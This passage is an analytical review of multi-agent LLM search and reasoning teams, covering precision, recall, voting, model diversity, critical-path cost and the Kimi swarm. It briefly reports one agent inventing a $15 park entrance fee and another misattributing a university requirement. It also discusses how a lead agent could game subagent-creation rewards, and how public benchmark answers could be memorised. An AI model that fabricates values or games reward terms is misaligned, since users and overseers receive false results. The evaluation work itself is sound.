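In Wong and colleagues' experiment, all seven single agents had item recall 12 to 20 points lower than their precision. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had a precision of 67.4% and a recall of 55.3%. Using a team instead of a single agent raised recall by an average of 5.6 points and precision by 2.8. Every model gained more recall than precision, though for o3 the two gains were almost equal. Some of the gain in precision may come from fewer unreadable tables, which score zero on both measures.

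The agents' records help explain the missing cells. One agent had to list the top five universities in each of five subjects, with application deadlines and fees. It searched for the rankings but never for the deadlines or fees. Another needed economic growth figures for each country in sub-Saharan Africa, but gave up after one search returned mostly regional totals. If a lead agent lists everything that is needed, it can reduce such gaps by giving each subject or country to a different subagent.

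Other mistakes put false information in the table. One agent found an entry requirement on the University of Houston's website and attributed it to Harvard. Another found no entrance fee for Everglades National Park on the date in question and made up one of $15. Adding subagents would prevent these errors only if one of them checked the source.

A missing row lowers only recall, but a wrong value in a row that belongs in the table lowers both precision and recall, because the team has returned an incorrect value and the correct one is still missing.

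### When more searching adds more mistakes

Suppose a buyer wants 100 names and three subagents each search for all of them. Each subagent has a 60% chance of finding any given name, independently of the others. Each also returns five wrong names, and no two subagents return the same wrong name.

| Rule for the final list | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one subagent's list | 60 | 5 | 92% | 60% |
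| Keep every name | 94 | 15 | 86% | 94% |
| Keep names that at least two subagents found | 65 | 0 | 100% | 65% |

The search is the same under the last two rules, and the conflict comes from how the lead agent combines the results. The lead agent can avoid much of this conflict by accepting names that at least two subagents found and checking the rest, which are about 44 names, 29 of them correct. The team then uses more tokens to preserve both recall and precision. But if the subagents all trusted the same bad website, they would agree on the same wrong names, and agreement would no longer be a useful test.

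The team in *WebSwarm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works in a similar way when the length of a list is unknown. Three agents search along different paths, and the team merges their candidates, removes duplicates and verifies the doubtful ones. On the English half of WideSearch, the full system had an item F1 of 74.4 and a strict success rate of 7%, compared with 64.6 and 4% for a single agent using the same model. InfoSeeker, another team in the comparison, raised item F1 to 71.9 but completed the same share of tables as the single agent, 4%.

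Song and colleagues report a much larger gain on hard questions, from 24.5 to 55.8. This gain is probably exaggerated, because they defined hard questions as those on which the single agent had scored lowest, and some of those low scores would have been bad luck. Yang and Shi identified the same problem in comparisons of single agents and teams.

### Tracking coverage during the search

An agent can't calculate recall during a search because it doesn't know the reference answer. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a team of agents a measure that it can calculate as it works. A lead agent plans a table, some subagents look for entities that belong in it, and others fill in the entities' attributes. All the agents share a map that marks each cell of the table as missing, filled, uncertain or unreachable. A cell counts as filled only when its value comes with a source and a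 supporting passage.

The team's coverage is

coverage = filled cells ÷ (cells in known rows + columns in tables that have no rows yet)

The second term in the denominator prevents an empty table from looking finished. If a plan has one completed table of 24 cells and another with three columns but no rows, coverage is 24/27, or 89%.

Suppose the team in the supplier example needs four facts about each supplier and has found six of the ten suppliers. It has 24 known cells to fill. If it has filled 18, coverage is 75%. Finding the other four suppliers raises the number of known cells to 40 and lowers coverage to 45%, even though the team has made progress. If it had stopped looking and filled the first 24 cells, coverage would have reached 100%, but recall would have been at most 60%.

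The formula uses known rows because nobody can count the unknown ones during an open-ended search. Coverage in this sense is useful for deciding which cells to work on next. If coverage and the amount of evidence both stop growing, the system treats the search as stalled and can change its strategy. But high coverage doesn't show that the list is complete or that its values are correct.

Zhang and colleagues compared SearchOS with other systems on WideSearch using the best of three runs, so these scores cannot be compared with averages from other studies.

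| System | Item precision | Item recall | Item F1 | Row F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent (ReAct) | 82.9 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 50.9 |
| A-MapReduce | 83.1 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 51.4 |
| Web2BigTable | 78.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 54.5 |
| SearchOS | 83.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 56.5 |

(The F1 scores are lower than the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside them. This can happen when F1 is calculated for each table and then averaged.)

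SearchOS found more than the single agent without losing precision. Its recall was 9.5 points higher and its precision 1.0 point higher. Part of the improvement came from 280 prewritten guides to searching and using particular websites, but without them the system still had a recall of 78.5 and a precision of 82.2.

Web2BigTable shows the conflict more clearly. Compared with the single agent, it gained 3.2 points of recall and lost 4.6 points of precision. It also had a lower item F1 than A-MapReduce but a higher row F1, so which of the two teams looks better depends on whether partly correct rows are useful.

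### Finding the right subject, then filling the table

Many WideSearch questions make the table's subject clear from the start. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also requires the agent to work out the subject. In one of its 220 questions, the agent must identify the badminton player Lin Dan from clues, then list his competition results from 2010 to 2020.

If the agent picks the wrong athlete, almost every cell will be wrong, and you can't tell why from item F1 alone. Lan and colleagues therefore score depth and width separately. For depth, they measure how often the agent identifies the main subject and calculate an F1 for the columns that identify each row. For width, they use the three WideSearch measures. They also record tokens and cost.

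The separate scores show that two groups of questions are hard for different reasons. Lan and colleagues made 135 of the questions by hiding the subject of a WideSearch question behind clues. Across the strongest models and agent systems, the answers to these named the right subject 89% of the time, but item F1 was only 35, so the main difficulty was filling in the table. For the other 85 questions, annotators took hard searches for a single answer and added a table. The answers to these named the right subject only 33% of the time, and item F1 was 9, so most attempts had gone wrong before the table could be useful.

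Systems that identify the subject better can still produce worse tables. The next comparison uses Claude Sonnet 4 without search tools and then in three agent systems.

| System | Main subject correct | F1 on identifying columns | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without tools | 58.0% | 32.6 | 19.9 |
| OWL | 67.4% | 30.1 | 20.4 |
| Smolagents | 63.0% | 21.6 | 14.5 |
| WebSailor | 70.9% | 42.0 | 32.9 |

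Smolagents named the right subject more often than the model without tools but had a much lower item F1. Lan and colleagues attribute the lower F1 to Smolagents reasoning too little before each search, which leads to imprecise queries. OWL, a multi-agent system, gained more than 9 points on the main subject but almost none on the table. These results mostly test the value of search tools and of each system's design. They don't compare a team with a single agent that has the same tools.

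On the English questions, Song and colleagues found that InfoSeeker had a higher item F1 than the single agent (55.1 against 46.6) but a lower strict success rate (2.6% against 4.0%). Those rates correspond to two and three perfect tables out of 76, so the difference is one table. When two systems almost never produce a perfect table, it takes many more questions to distinguish them by strict success than by item F1.

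### WideSearch scores in 2026

The 2025 results are now far out of date. The best strict success rate was 5.1% in the first published version of *WideSearch* and 7% in Wong and colleagues' 2026 conference version. By August 2026, single models were completing about a fifth of the tables. The next table gives OpenRouter's results for four models using the same search provider and up to 25 turns. The last column, calculated from the other two, is each model's average item F1 on the tables it failed to complete.

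| Model | Item F1 | Complete tables | Item F1 on incomplete tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0 | 21.0% | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4 | 22.0% | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1 | 20.0% | 71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 20.2% | 60 |

The best of these models roughly match the people who worked alone in Wong and colleagues' experiment, although those people attempted only 20 questions. The models read only search excerpts, so an agent that can open full web pages might do better. The questions are public, and OpenRouter warns that models may come to memorize the answers.

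GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by almost 16 points on item F1 but by less than one point on complete tables. Someone who can use only perfect tables would therefore have little reason to prefer either model, but anyone who plans to correct the table by hand should prefer Sol, because its failed tables need much less work.

More searching improved both measures for Sol. Going from one turn to 25 raised its item F1 from 79.8 to 84.0 and the share of tables it completed from 13% to 21%. With OpenAI's own search tool, going from 5 turns to 25 raised item F1 from 78.4 to 81.8, but complete tables went from 17% to 16%.

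*Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced a "swarm" of parallel subagents for the model of the same name. LLM Stats' *WideSearch* leaderboard lists that model at 79.0% and its successor, Kimi K2.6, at 80.8%. Small differences between such scores mean little, since researchers use different search tools, numbers of runs and graders. *Web$hell* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader instead of GPT-4.1.

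*Web$hell* and *FALCA* (2026) report only item F1 for WideSearch. *FALCA* describes the challenge as covering as much as possible without irrelevant, duplicate or incorrect entries, which item F1 measures. But item F1 doesn't show whether a system produces some perfect tables and some bad ones, or makes a few mistakes in every table.

### A lawyer and a buyer

Suppose 100 documents in a company's archive are relevant to a lawsuit. Team X returns 60 documents, of which 57 are relevant. Team Y returns 400, of which 95 are relevant.

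| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 24% |
| Recall | 57% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Relevant documents missed | 43 | 5 |
| Irrelevant documents to read | 3 | 305 |

Team X has a much higher F1 score. But if missing a relevant document harms the lawyer 100 times as much as reading an irrelevant one, Team X's mistakes do 4,303 units of harm and Team Y's do 805. The lawyer should choose by recall, but limit the number of irrelevant documents to what someone has time to read.

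Now suppose the lists contain suppliers, and a buyer will call three at random. The chance that all three are suitable is about 86% with Team X's list and 1% with Team Y's. The buyer doesn't need the other suitable suppliers, so precision is the better measure.

Row F1 suits someone who needs complete records. For example, a company that will mail a contract to every address on a list can't use a row with the right name and the wrong address. Item F1 suits a draft that someone will correct, especially if each missing or wrong cell takes about the same time to fix.

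Strict success is the right measure when a table will go into another program or a publication without anyone checking it. The chance of a perfect table depends heavily on its length, so the benchmark's tables should be about as long as the user's.

All three measures give every column equal weight. In the clinic example, the one wrong cell listed a clinic as open on Saturday when the reference table has it closed. This error lowered the scores as much as a wrong county would have, even though it could send a patient there on a day the clinic is closed.

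## Does a team succeed if only one member has the right answer?

Wong and colleagues reported the best of four runs, which they picked using the reference answers. A team working on a new question has no reference answers, so one member may have the right answer while the team submits a wrong one.

Suppose five agents answer the same question. The table scores them by their best attempt, by the answer the team submits, and by the share of members who are right.

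| Answers from the five agents | Best attempt | Submitted answer, if the most common one wins | Members who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, three with the same wrong answer | Right | Wrong | 40% |
| Two right, three with different wrong answers | Right | Right | 40% |
| Three right, two wrong | Right | Right | 60% |

A team can be scored on its best attempt when something can test every attempt, such as a proof checker or a complete set of software tests. If the user receives only one answer and can't check it, the score should depend on whether that answer is right. The share of agents that are right matters when each agent acts on its own answer. The benchmark Silo-Bench is stricter and requires every agent to be right.

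### Five agents that are each right 30% of the time

If each of k agents is right with probability p, independently of the others, their best-of-k score is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for repeated attempts by one model. For p = 0.3 and k = 5, this is 83%. A majority vote needs at least three right answers, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16%

The same five agents therefore score 83% or 16%, and the vote does worse than one agent alone. Adding agents widens the gap.

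| Each agent's accuracy | Best of 5 | Majority of 5 | Best of 15 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 99.5% | 5% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | over 99.9% | 79% |

A vote helps when agents are usually right and hurts when they are usually wrong. The 16% applies when the right answer needs more than half the votes, as it does if only one wrong answer is possible. If no two wrong answers match and the most common answer wins, two right agents are enough, and the five agents score about 54% with ties broken at random.

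These figures also assume that the agents make independent mistakes. If all five were always right or wrong together, they would do no better than one agent on either score. The best attempt and the majority vote would both score 30% when each agent is right 30% of the time. For agents that are right 60% of the time, the vote would fall from 68% to 60%.

The term "coverage", for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, comes from 2024 work on repeated sampling, in particular *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown and colleagues. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes their result as a roughly log-linear relationship between performance and the number of samples, so each tenfold increase in samples improves performance by about the same amount.

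A mix of easy and hard problems can produce that pattern. Suppose a model solves a third of a test's problems on 1 attempt in 2, another third on 1 in 20 and the last third on 1 in 200. One attempt per problem would solve about 19% of them, ten attempts 48% and a hundred attempts 80%. Each tenfold increase adds about 30 points because it brings another group of problems within reach.

### How many independent agents are there?

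In 1913 Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling a rope, in which the output per person fell as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar loss among language models. They convert a team of N agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective team size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always match. If ρ is 0.5, a team of 30 counts as about 1.9 independent agents, and no team, however large, can count as more than 2.

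In one test, 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 198 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA. Each copy first answered alone, then revised its answers twice. Before revising, it read the other copies' answers in the debate version, only its own answers in the self-correction version, and answers to unrelated questions in the placebo version.

| What agents read before revising | All 30 agreed | All 30 agreed on a wrong answer |
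|---|---|---|
| The other agents' answers | 76% | 48% |
| Their own answer | 57% | 35% |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 24% | 11% |

Unanimous answers were wrong 63% of the time after debate and 61% of the time after self-correction, so agreement was not a sign that the team was right.

The submitted answer was about as accurate after debate (31.8%) as after self-correction (31.3%). But debate limited how much a better way of choosing among the agents' answers could help. When all 30 agents give the same wrong answer, even a perfect judge has no right answer to pick, so the best-of-30 score could be at most 52% after debate, compared with 65% after self-correction.

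The 48% was the highest rate among the three tasks in this experiment. On a set of hard mathematics problems, 26% of debates ended in unanimous error. Agents did learn from one another on these problems. In teams of ten, 8.8% of agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and only 0.5% switched from right to wrong. But teams of 30 got 26.4% of the problems right after debate and 28.2% after self-correction, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate can therefore raise the share of members who are right without giving the team a better answer than self-correction would.

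### Teams that mix different models

Agents built on different models may make different mistakes. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. Their explanation is that a second agent adds almost no new evidence if it reasons in the same way as the first.

The kind of diversity matters, though. Yang and colleagues also tested agents that drew on the same models but had different personas, meaning different instructions about who they were. On a set of school mathematics problems, two agents with different personas scored 87.3% by voting, lower than the 89.7% scored by 16 agents with the same persona.

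Bertalanič and Fortuna found only small gains from mixing models in debate. They calculated an effective team size from how varied the final answers were. With three model families in a team of 30, the effective size rose from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA and from 1.79 to 2.25 on the mathematics problems.

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested mixed teams on 11 problems that a program can score, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the main benchmark ran each combination of task and setup five times. Apart from two tasks on which every setup scored zero, the mixed team never scored zero, while every team made up of a single model did so on at least one task.

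A more controlled test used three of the tasks, with ten runs per combination and 120 in total. Mixing models raised the score by 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gain was only 0.014 without one task, which was based on a Paul Erdős problem, and that smaller gain could easily have been due to chance. Ann and colleagues therefore warn that the benefit of mixing models depends on the task.

On the Erdős task, GPT-4o gave the same trivial answer in every run, and that answer happened to score best. GPT-4o alone averaged 0.710 in the main benchmark, while the mixed team averaged 0.568 in the controlled test when it submitted its best-scoring proposal. The gain on this task therefore came mostly from having GPT-4o on the team, and a developer could get that gain more cheaply by using GPT-4o alone.

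Ann and colleagues then measured what interaction added, compared with letting the agents work independently.

| How the agents interacted | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revised the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| A reviewer criticized a solution and another agent refined it | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Agents debated | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| A planner divided the task among the agents | −0.163 | −0.145 |
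| Agents worked alone, then one combined their proposals | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Sharing full solutions slightly helped teams made up of copies of one model but hurt mixed teams. Ann and colleagues call this loss the interaction tax and argue that agents that read one another's full solutions stop exploring different approaches.

Their evidence for the loss is better than their evidence for its cause. The average distance between the agents' solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 when one agent combined the proposals, but that method did not hurt mixed teams. Debate hurt mixed teams more than the other two ways of sharing full solutions, yet the distance after debate was still 0.312. Debate may have erased differences that this measure misses, or it may have lowered scores in some other way.

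### Choosing which answer to submit

A varied set of answers helps only if the team can recognize a good one. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, call this the selection bottleneck. They measure the quality of a selector as

s = (average quality of the chosen answer − average quality of all answers) ÷ (average quality of the best answer − average quality of all answers)

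Choosing at random gives s = 0, and always choosing the best answer gives s = 1.

Suppose three models produce answers with average qualities of 60, 70 and 80. Their overall average is 70, but the best of the three answers averages 86, because the weaker models sometimes win. To beat the strongest model alone, the team needs a selector with

s > (80 − 70) ÷ (86 − 70) = 0.625

The mixed team does better than the strongest model alone when s = 0.8, with an average of 82.8, but worse when s = 0.5, with an average of 78.

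Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 tasks, including coding, ethics and summaries. The mixed team consisted of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its win rate is the share of comparisons it won against a single Claude Opus answer, counting each tie as half a win.

| Way of producing the final answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of three other models picked one | 0.810 | 0.611 |
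| The agents voted for one | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Another model combined all three | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original judges also picked the panel's winning answers, so they were partly grading their own choices. With independent judges, the panel's lead over an even result fell from 0.310 to 0.111, but the three methods ranked in the same order.

Three copies of Claude Opus gained almost nothing from the panel, with a win rate of 0.512, and the independent judges called every comparison a tie. The threshold formula assumes that copies of a model give the selector equally good answers to choose from, which was true here. That assumption would be false for a model that solves a problem only on some attempts, which is when best-of-k is most useful.

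Combining answers did badly in this study but not in Ann and colleagues' experiments, probably because their combining agent could see each proposal's score. On five of seven tasks it copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time, so in practice it was selecting one answer. A model asked to combine three essays has no such scores.

Some teams let the agents decide whose work to submit. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), several agents work on the same task in parallel and can ask each other specific questions when they need help. The system then submits one agent's result, based on how confident each agent says it is. It can therefore submit a wrong result from a confident agent over a right one from a less confident agent. The team's score includes that mistake, but a best-of-k score would not, because one of the agents was right.

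In *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026), a lead model requests new solutions, compares them and submits one for verification. This system scored 4.7 to 18.0 points higher than a single call to the same model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The single-call baseline makes only one attempt, so the gain doesn't show whether the lead model's decisions are better than a simple vote among the same number of attempts.

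### When agents should not all agree

Some tasks need several different actions at once, so the team has no reason to settle on one answer. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, simulated drones that respond to disasters on a 10-by-10 grid. Coverage here means the share of disasters contained within two rounds of becoming severe.

| How the drones decided | Coverage |
|---|---|
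| Discussed, then each chose for itself | 0.952 |
| Each chose for itself without discussion | 0.843 |
| Chose at random | 0.754 |
| Discussed, then all followed the majority | 0.679 |

Forced agreement did worse than choosing at random because it sent every drone to the same place. The task rewards drones for spreading out, much like the tasks where Amir and colleagues found a heterogeneity gain. In the more informative comparison, between the top two rows, discussion raised coverage by 11 points when the drones could still act differently afterward.

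Coverage was highest when the drones disagreed moderately. It averaged less than 0.80 when all the drones made the same choice, peaked when their choices were about 2 to 3.5 units from the group's average choice, and fell again when they were further apart. This pattern did not hold for the drones' assigned roles, as teams with conflicting roles did as well as teams with moderately different ones (0.969 and 0.968).

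### When communicating agents beat independent ones

The best evidence that communication helps comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). They tested copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar grid games with no instructions. An agent has to work out the rules by playing and use what it learns on later levels. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, so Park and colleagues chose a weaker model with room to improve.

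The agents had no leader or assigned roles. They shared files and a log of their discoveries and failures. Park and colleagues call the score of k such agents team@k. A game counted as solved if any member completed every level. The same rule applied to independent agents, so both scores measure the best attempt.

| Number of agents | Independent | Communicating | Independent agents needed to match the team |
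|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Each communicating agent was therefore worth about four independent ones in a team of three, and more than six in a team of five. But these are averages over 25 games, of which teams of five solved only four.

To estimate best-of-k, Park and colleagues ran a single agent 64 times on each game. If s of n runs succeed, the chance that k runs drawn from them include a success is

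1 − C(n − s, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The last column below applies this formula to 33 agents.

| Game | Single-agent successes in 64 runs | Best of 5 | Team of 5 | Best of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| AR25 | 1 | 8% | 20% | 52% |
| SB26 | 1 | 8% | 15% | 52% |

The 33 independent agents match the team's average by solving different games. They do much better on AR25 and SB26 but never solve LP85, which the team usually solves. The number 33 also depends on one lucky run in each of two games. With one more success in each, about 21 independent agents would have been enough. The advantage of communicating on FT09 and LP85 is too large to explain by this kind of luck.

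Communication also helped the average member. ARC-AGI-3's official score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needs. An agent working alone averaged 3.8%, while the average member of a team of five scored 8.9%, about the same as the best of five independent agents. The team's best member scored 13.6%.

To get these results, teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but matching a team's success rate with more independent agents would take 3.8 to 4.9 times the team's tokens. Independent agents did better up to about 400,000 written tokens per agent. Five communicating agents that had to share one agent's action budget did worse than a single agent on both games that Park and colleagues tested.

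Teams also did well on longer research problems. One was to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 runs by teams of three filled 94.5% of the space, and the best of 60 runs by single agents filled 88.3%. Both groups had the same total agent-hours. These are only the best runs, so we can't tell from them how a typical team would do.

In another test, four agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The communicating team produced a 1,957-byte program. The best program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the smallest known program by a human was 2,461 bytes.

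### Why communication helps in some studies and hurts in others

A team's performance depends partly on whether its agents can build on each other's partial progress. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would need 1 hour for the first and 9 for the second, while agent B would need 8 and 2. Working alone, each would finish in 10 hours. If A shares its result after the first stage, B can finish the second by hour 3.

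Park and colleagues write this as

independent time = the smallest, over agents, of (the sum of an agent's stage times)

team time = the sum, over stages, of (the smallest stage time of any agent)

The team can never be slower in this model, which assumes that sharing takes no time and that agents keep searching in different ways afterward. With only one stage, the two times are equal. A multiple-choice science question is close to the one-stage case, since an agent has few intermediate results to pass on and the others can't easily tell whether its reasoning is right.

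If agents start to copy one another, the team also loses independent attempts. When k agents follow only g different approaches, their chance of at least one success falls to

1 − (1 − p)^g

Five agents that follow two approaches would have a 51% chance at p = 0.3, instead of 83%.

The ability to check progress also matters. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, one agent solved 52.5% and two communicating agents solved 60.7%. Two independent agents solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if at least one of them solved it. Some tasks come with tests that check only part of what the final grader requires, so agents may build on work that looks correct but isn't.

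The scoring also favored the independent pair, because the grader counted the better of their two results, while the team had to produce a single result. The gap is about one and a half tasks. A user who couldn't tell which independent result was right might well prefer the team.

Ann and colleagues' experiments show that a team's success depends heavily on whether its members can find the fault in a proposed solution. In one task, agents chose items to fit a weight limit. A critic can easily see that a selection is too heavy and suggest removing something. Mixed teams produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 debates, compared with 2 of 10 for same-model teams. In another task, agents had to choose numbers from 1 to 100 so that no three were evenly spaced. A program can check this exactly, but a language model struggles to find the three numbers that break the rule. Mixed teams produced a valid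 solution in none of 10 debates, compared with 6 of 10 for same-model teams.

What the agents share doesn't fully explain the difference. Park and colleagues' agents could also read complete solutions, but they were instructed to choose different approaches at the start, to adopt another agent's approach only after it had produced a clearly better result, and to keep at least one meaningful variation of their own.

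In the digit-recognition test, three agents adopted the fourth's design within ten minutes and then worked on different parts of it. Later, one agent had a program of 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970. It kept the distinctive part of its own program, added a part from the best one and got down to 1,959 bytes. The team would have missed that improvement if it had discarded every solution except the best.

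Ann and colleagues also used less computation, giving each run 200,000 tokens and ten minutes, while Park and colleagues' teams wrote millions of tokens and sometimes worked for days. The smaller budget is below the level at which communication began to help on ARC-AGI-3, although that level may be different for other tasks.

The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. Park and colleagues used only copies of the same model, and Ann and colleagues found that such teams usually gained a little from sharing solutions. Neither study gave a mixed-model team days of computation and a reliable score to work with, so we don't know whether the interaction tax would persist under those conditions.

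## What counts as efficient when agents work in parallel?

A team can finish sooner than a single agent and still do more work. Suppose a lead agent spends 2 steps planning a search, where a step is one action such as a web query. Ten subagents then take 6 steps each at the same time, and the lead agent spends 2 more steps assembling their results. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another:

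2 + 6 + 2 = 10 steps

The total work is much larger:

2 + (10 × 6) + 2 = 64 steps

A user waiting for the answer cares about the critical path of 10 steps, while whoever pays the bill cares about the total of 64, because every subagent's tokens cost money. For a data centre, the total determines how long its chips are busy, but the peak of ten agents running at once also matters. If the data centre had room for only five at a time, the subagents would run in two batches, and the critical path would grow to 16 steps while the total stayed at 64.

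An uneven division of the work also lengthens the wait. If nine subagents took 5 steps and the tenth took 15, the total would again be 64, but the user would wait 19 steps.

Adding subagents shortens the critical path, but each additional one shortens it by less. Suppose the 60 steps of searching can be split evenly among any number of subagents, but each subagent first spends one step reading its instructions.

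| Subagents | Critical path | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 69 |
| 10 | 11 | 74 |
| 20 | 8 | 84 |
| 60 | 6 | 124 |

Going from 20 subagents to 60 saves 2 steps of waiting but adds 40 steps of work. Adding subagents cannot remove the 4 steps of planning and assembly.

### The same two hours at three prices

Teams that run for the same length of time can cost very different amounts. *SoL-Pi* (2026) presents a more economical harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages what it reads. In one test, three systems each had two hours to make a low-level program run in as few machine cycles as possible.

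| System | Cost | Cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | $39.20 | 1,333 |
| Lead agent with 20 workers, standard harness | $82.12 | 1,366 |
| Lead agent with 20 workers, SoL-Pi harness | $60.11 | 1,127 |

With the standard harness, the team cost twice as much as the single agent and produced a slower program. With the new harness, the team cost 53% more than the single agent and produced a program that needed 15% fewer cycles. Whether the faster program is worth the extra $21 depends on how often it will run. Both the single agent and the SoL-Pi team passed all eight of the task's speed thresholds, so the single agent was the better choice for someone who only needed to pass.

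Each system ran only once, and the workers used a different model from the single agent, so this is weak evidence about teams in general.

### Training a lead agent to save time

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a measure of the critical path in training Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. In swarm mode, the model leads up to 100 subagents, which it creates as needed.

Training changed only the lead agent. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the lead agent treated their reports like any other information from outside. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, explains that whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did. If all the agents were trained on that result, some subagents would be penalized for other agents' mistakes.

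The report divides a run into stages. In each stage the lead agent acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of subagents. The measure is

critical steps = sum over stages of (lead agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

In the example with ten subagents, the first planning step is a stage that counts as 1. The second planning step starts the subagents, so its stage counts as 1 + 6 = 7. The two assembly steps add 1 each, for a total of 10.

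Moonshot limited runs by critical steps instead of total steps. Under a limit of 10 critical steps, an agent working alone can take 10 steps, while the team in the example can take 64. The lead agent therefore has a reason to divide the work. However, critical steps only approximate time, since one step may take a second and another several minutes.

### Doing everything alone, or creating pointless subagents

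A lead agent in training can learn to do all the work itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Early attempts at delegation often fail, so the agent may never learn that good delegation would have helped. To counter this, Moonshot rewarded the agent for creating subagents and trained it on tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as downloading many files or reading many long documents.

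But a reward for creating subagents invites the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, where the lead agent creates many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. Moonshot therefore added a second reward for the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The full reward is

reward = λ₁ × (creating subagents) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

A lead agent could collect the second reward by handing out trivial subtasks, but the weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counts.

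These measures do more to address pointless subagents that replace useful work than those that run alongside it. If the team in the example added ten useless subagents that took 6 steps each, its total work would rise from 64 steps to 124, but its critical steps would stay at 10. The report correctly says that such extra subagents bring "little benefit" under the measure, but they incur no penalty either. A developer who also wanted a low bill would have to include total tokens in the reward.

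### What the swarm gained

All the results in the next table are Moonshot's own. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. The WideSearch figures are item F1.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Moonshot designed the internal benchmark's tasks to suit parallel work, so a large gain there is unsurprising.

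The swarm's lead on BrowseComp shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.5 when it is compared with a stronger single agent. The single agent that scored 60.6 had no way to manage a long history. When Moonshot let a single agent discard its history whenever it grew too long, the agent scored 74.9. Much of the swarm's advantage probably came from spreading what it read over many agents, so that none of them filled its context window.

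The saving in time is larger. Moonshot reports in its announcement, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, that the swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same item F1 on WideSearch. The saving grew with the target F1. At a target of 30%, the single agent took about 1.8 units of time and the swarm took 0.6. At 70%, the single agent took over 7 units and the swarm took 1.6.

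Neither the report's section on the swarm nor the announcement gives total tokens for these results, so we can't tell whether the swarm was efficient for whoever pays for it. The step limits allowed it to do far more work than its critical steps suggest. On BrowseComp, the lead agent could take only 15 steps, but each subagent could take 100. A later help page, Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, warns that swarm tasks use "significantly more quota" than ordinary ones, but doesn't give a figure.

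### Later Kimi models

In April 2026 Moonshot raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. On BrowseComp, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports 83.2 for a single agent that can discard its history and 86.3 for the swarm. This 3.1-point lead is close to the 3.5 points for K2.5 in the same comparison. The swarm's failure rate was about 14% lower than the single agent's with K2.5 and 18% lower with K2.6.

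On WideSearch, the leaderboard scores compare K2.5 running as a swarm (79.0) with K2.6 running as a single agent (80.8).

The results table in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, published in July, has no swarm scores. A single K3 agent scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, and 90.4 when it kept its whole history in a context window of a million tokens. An agent with a window that large has less need for subagents to hold information, though they could still save time. Moonshot still offers a K3 swarm, and its help page, *Agent Swarm*, still lists the time saving of 3 to 4.5 times that Moonshot first reported for K2.5.

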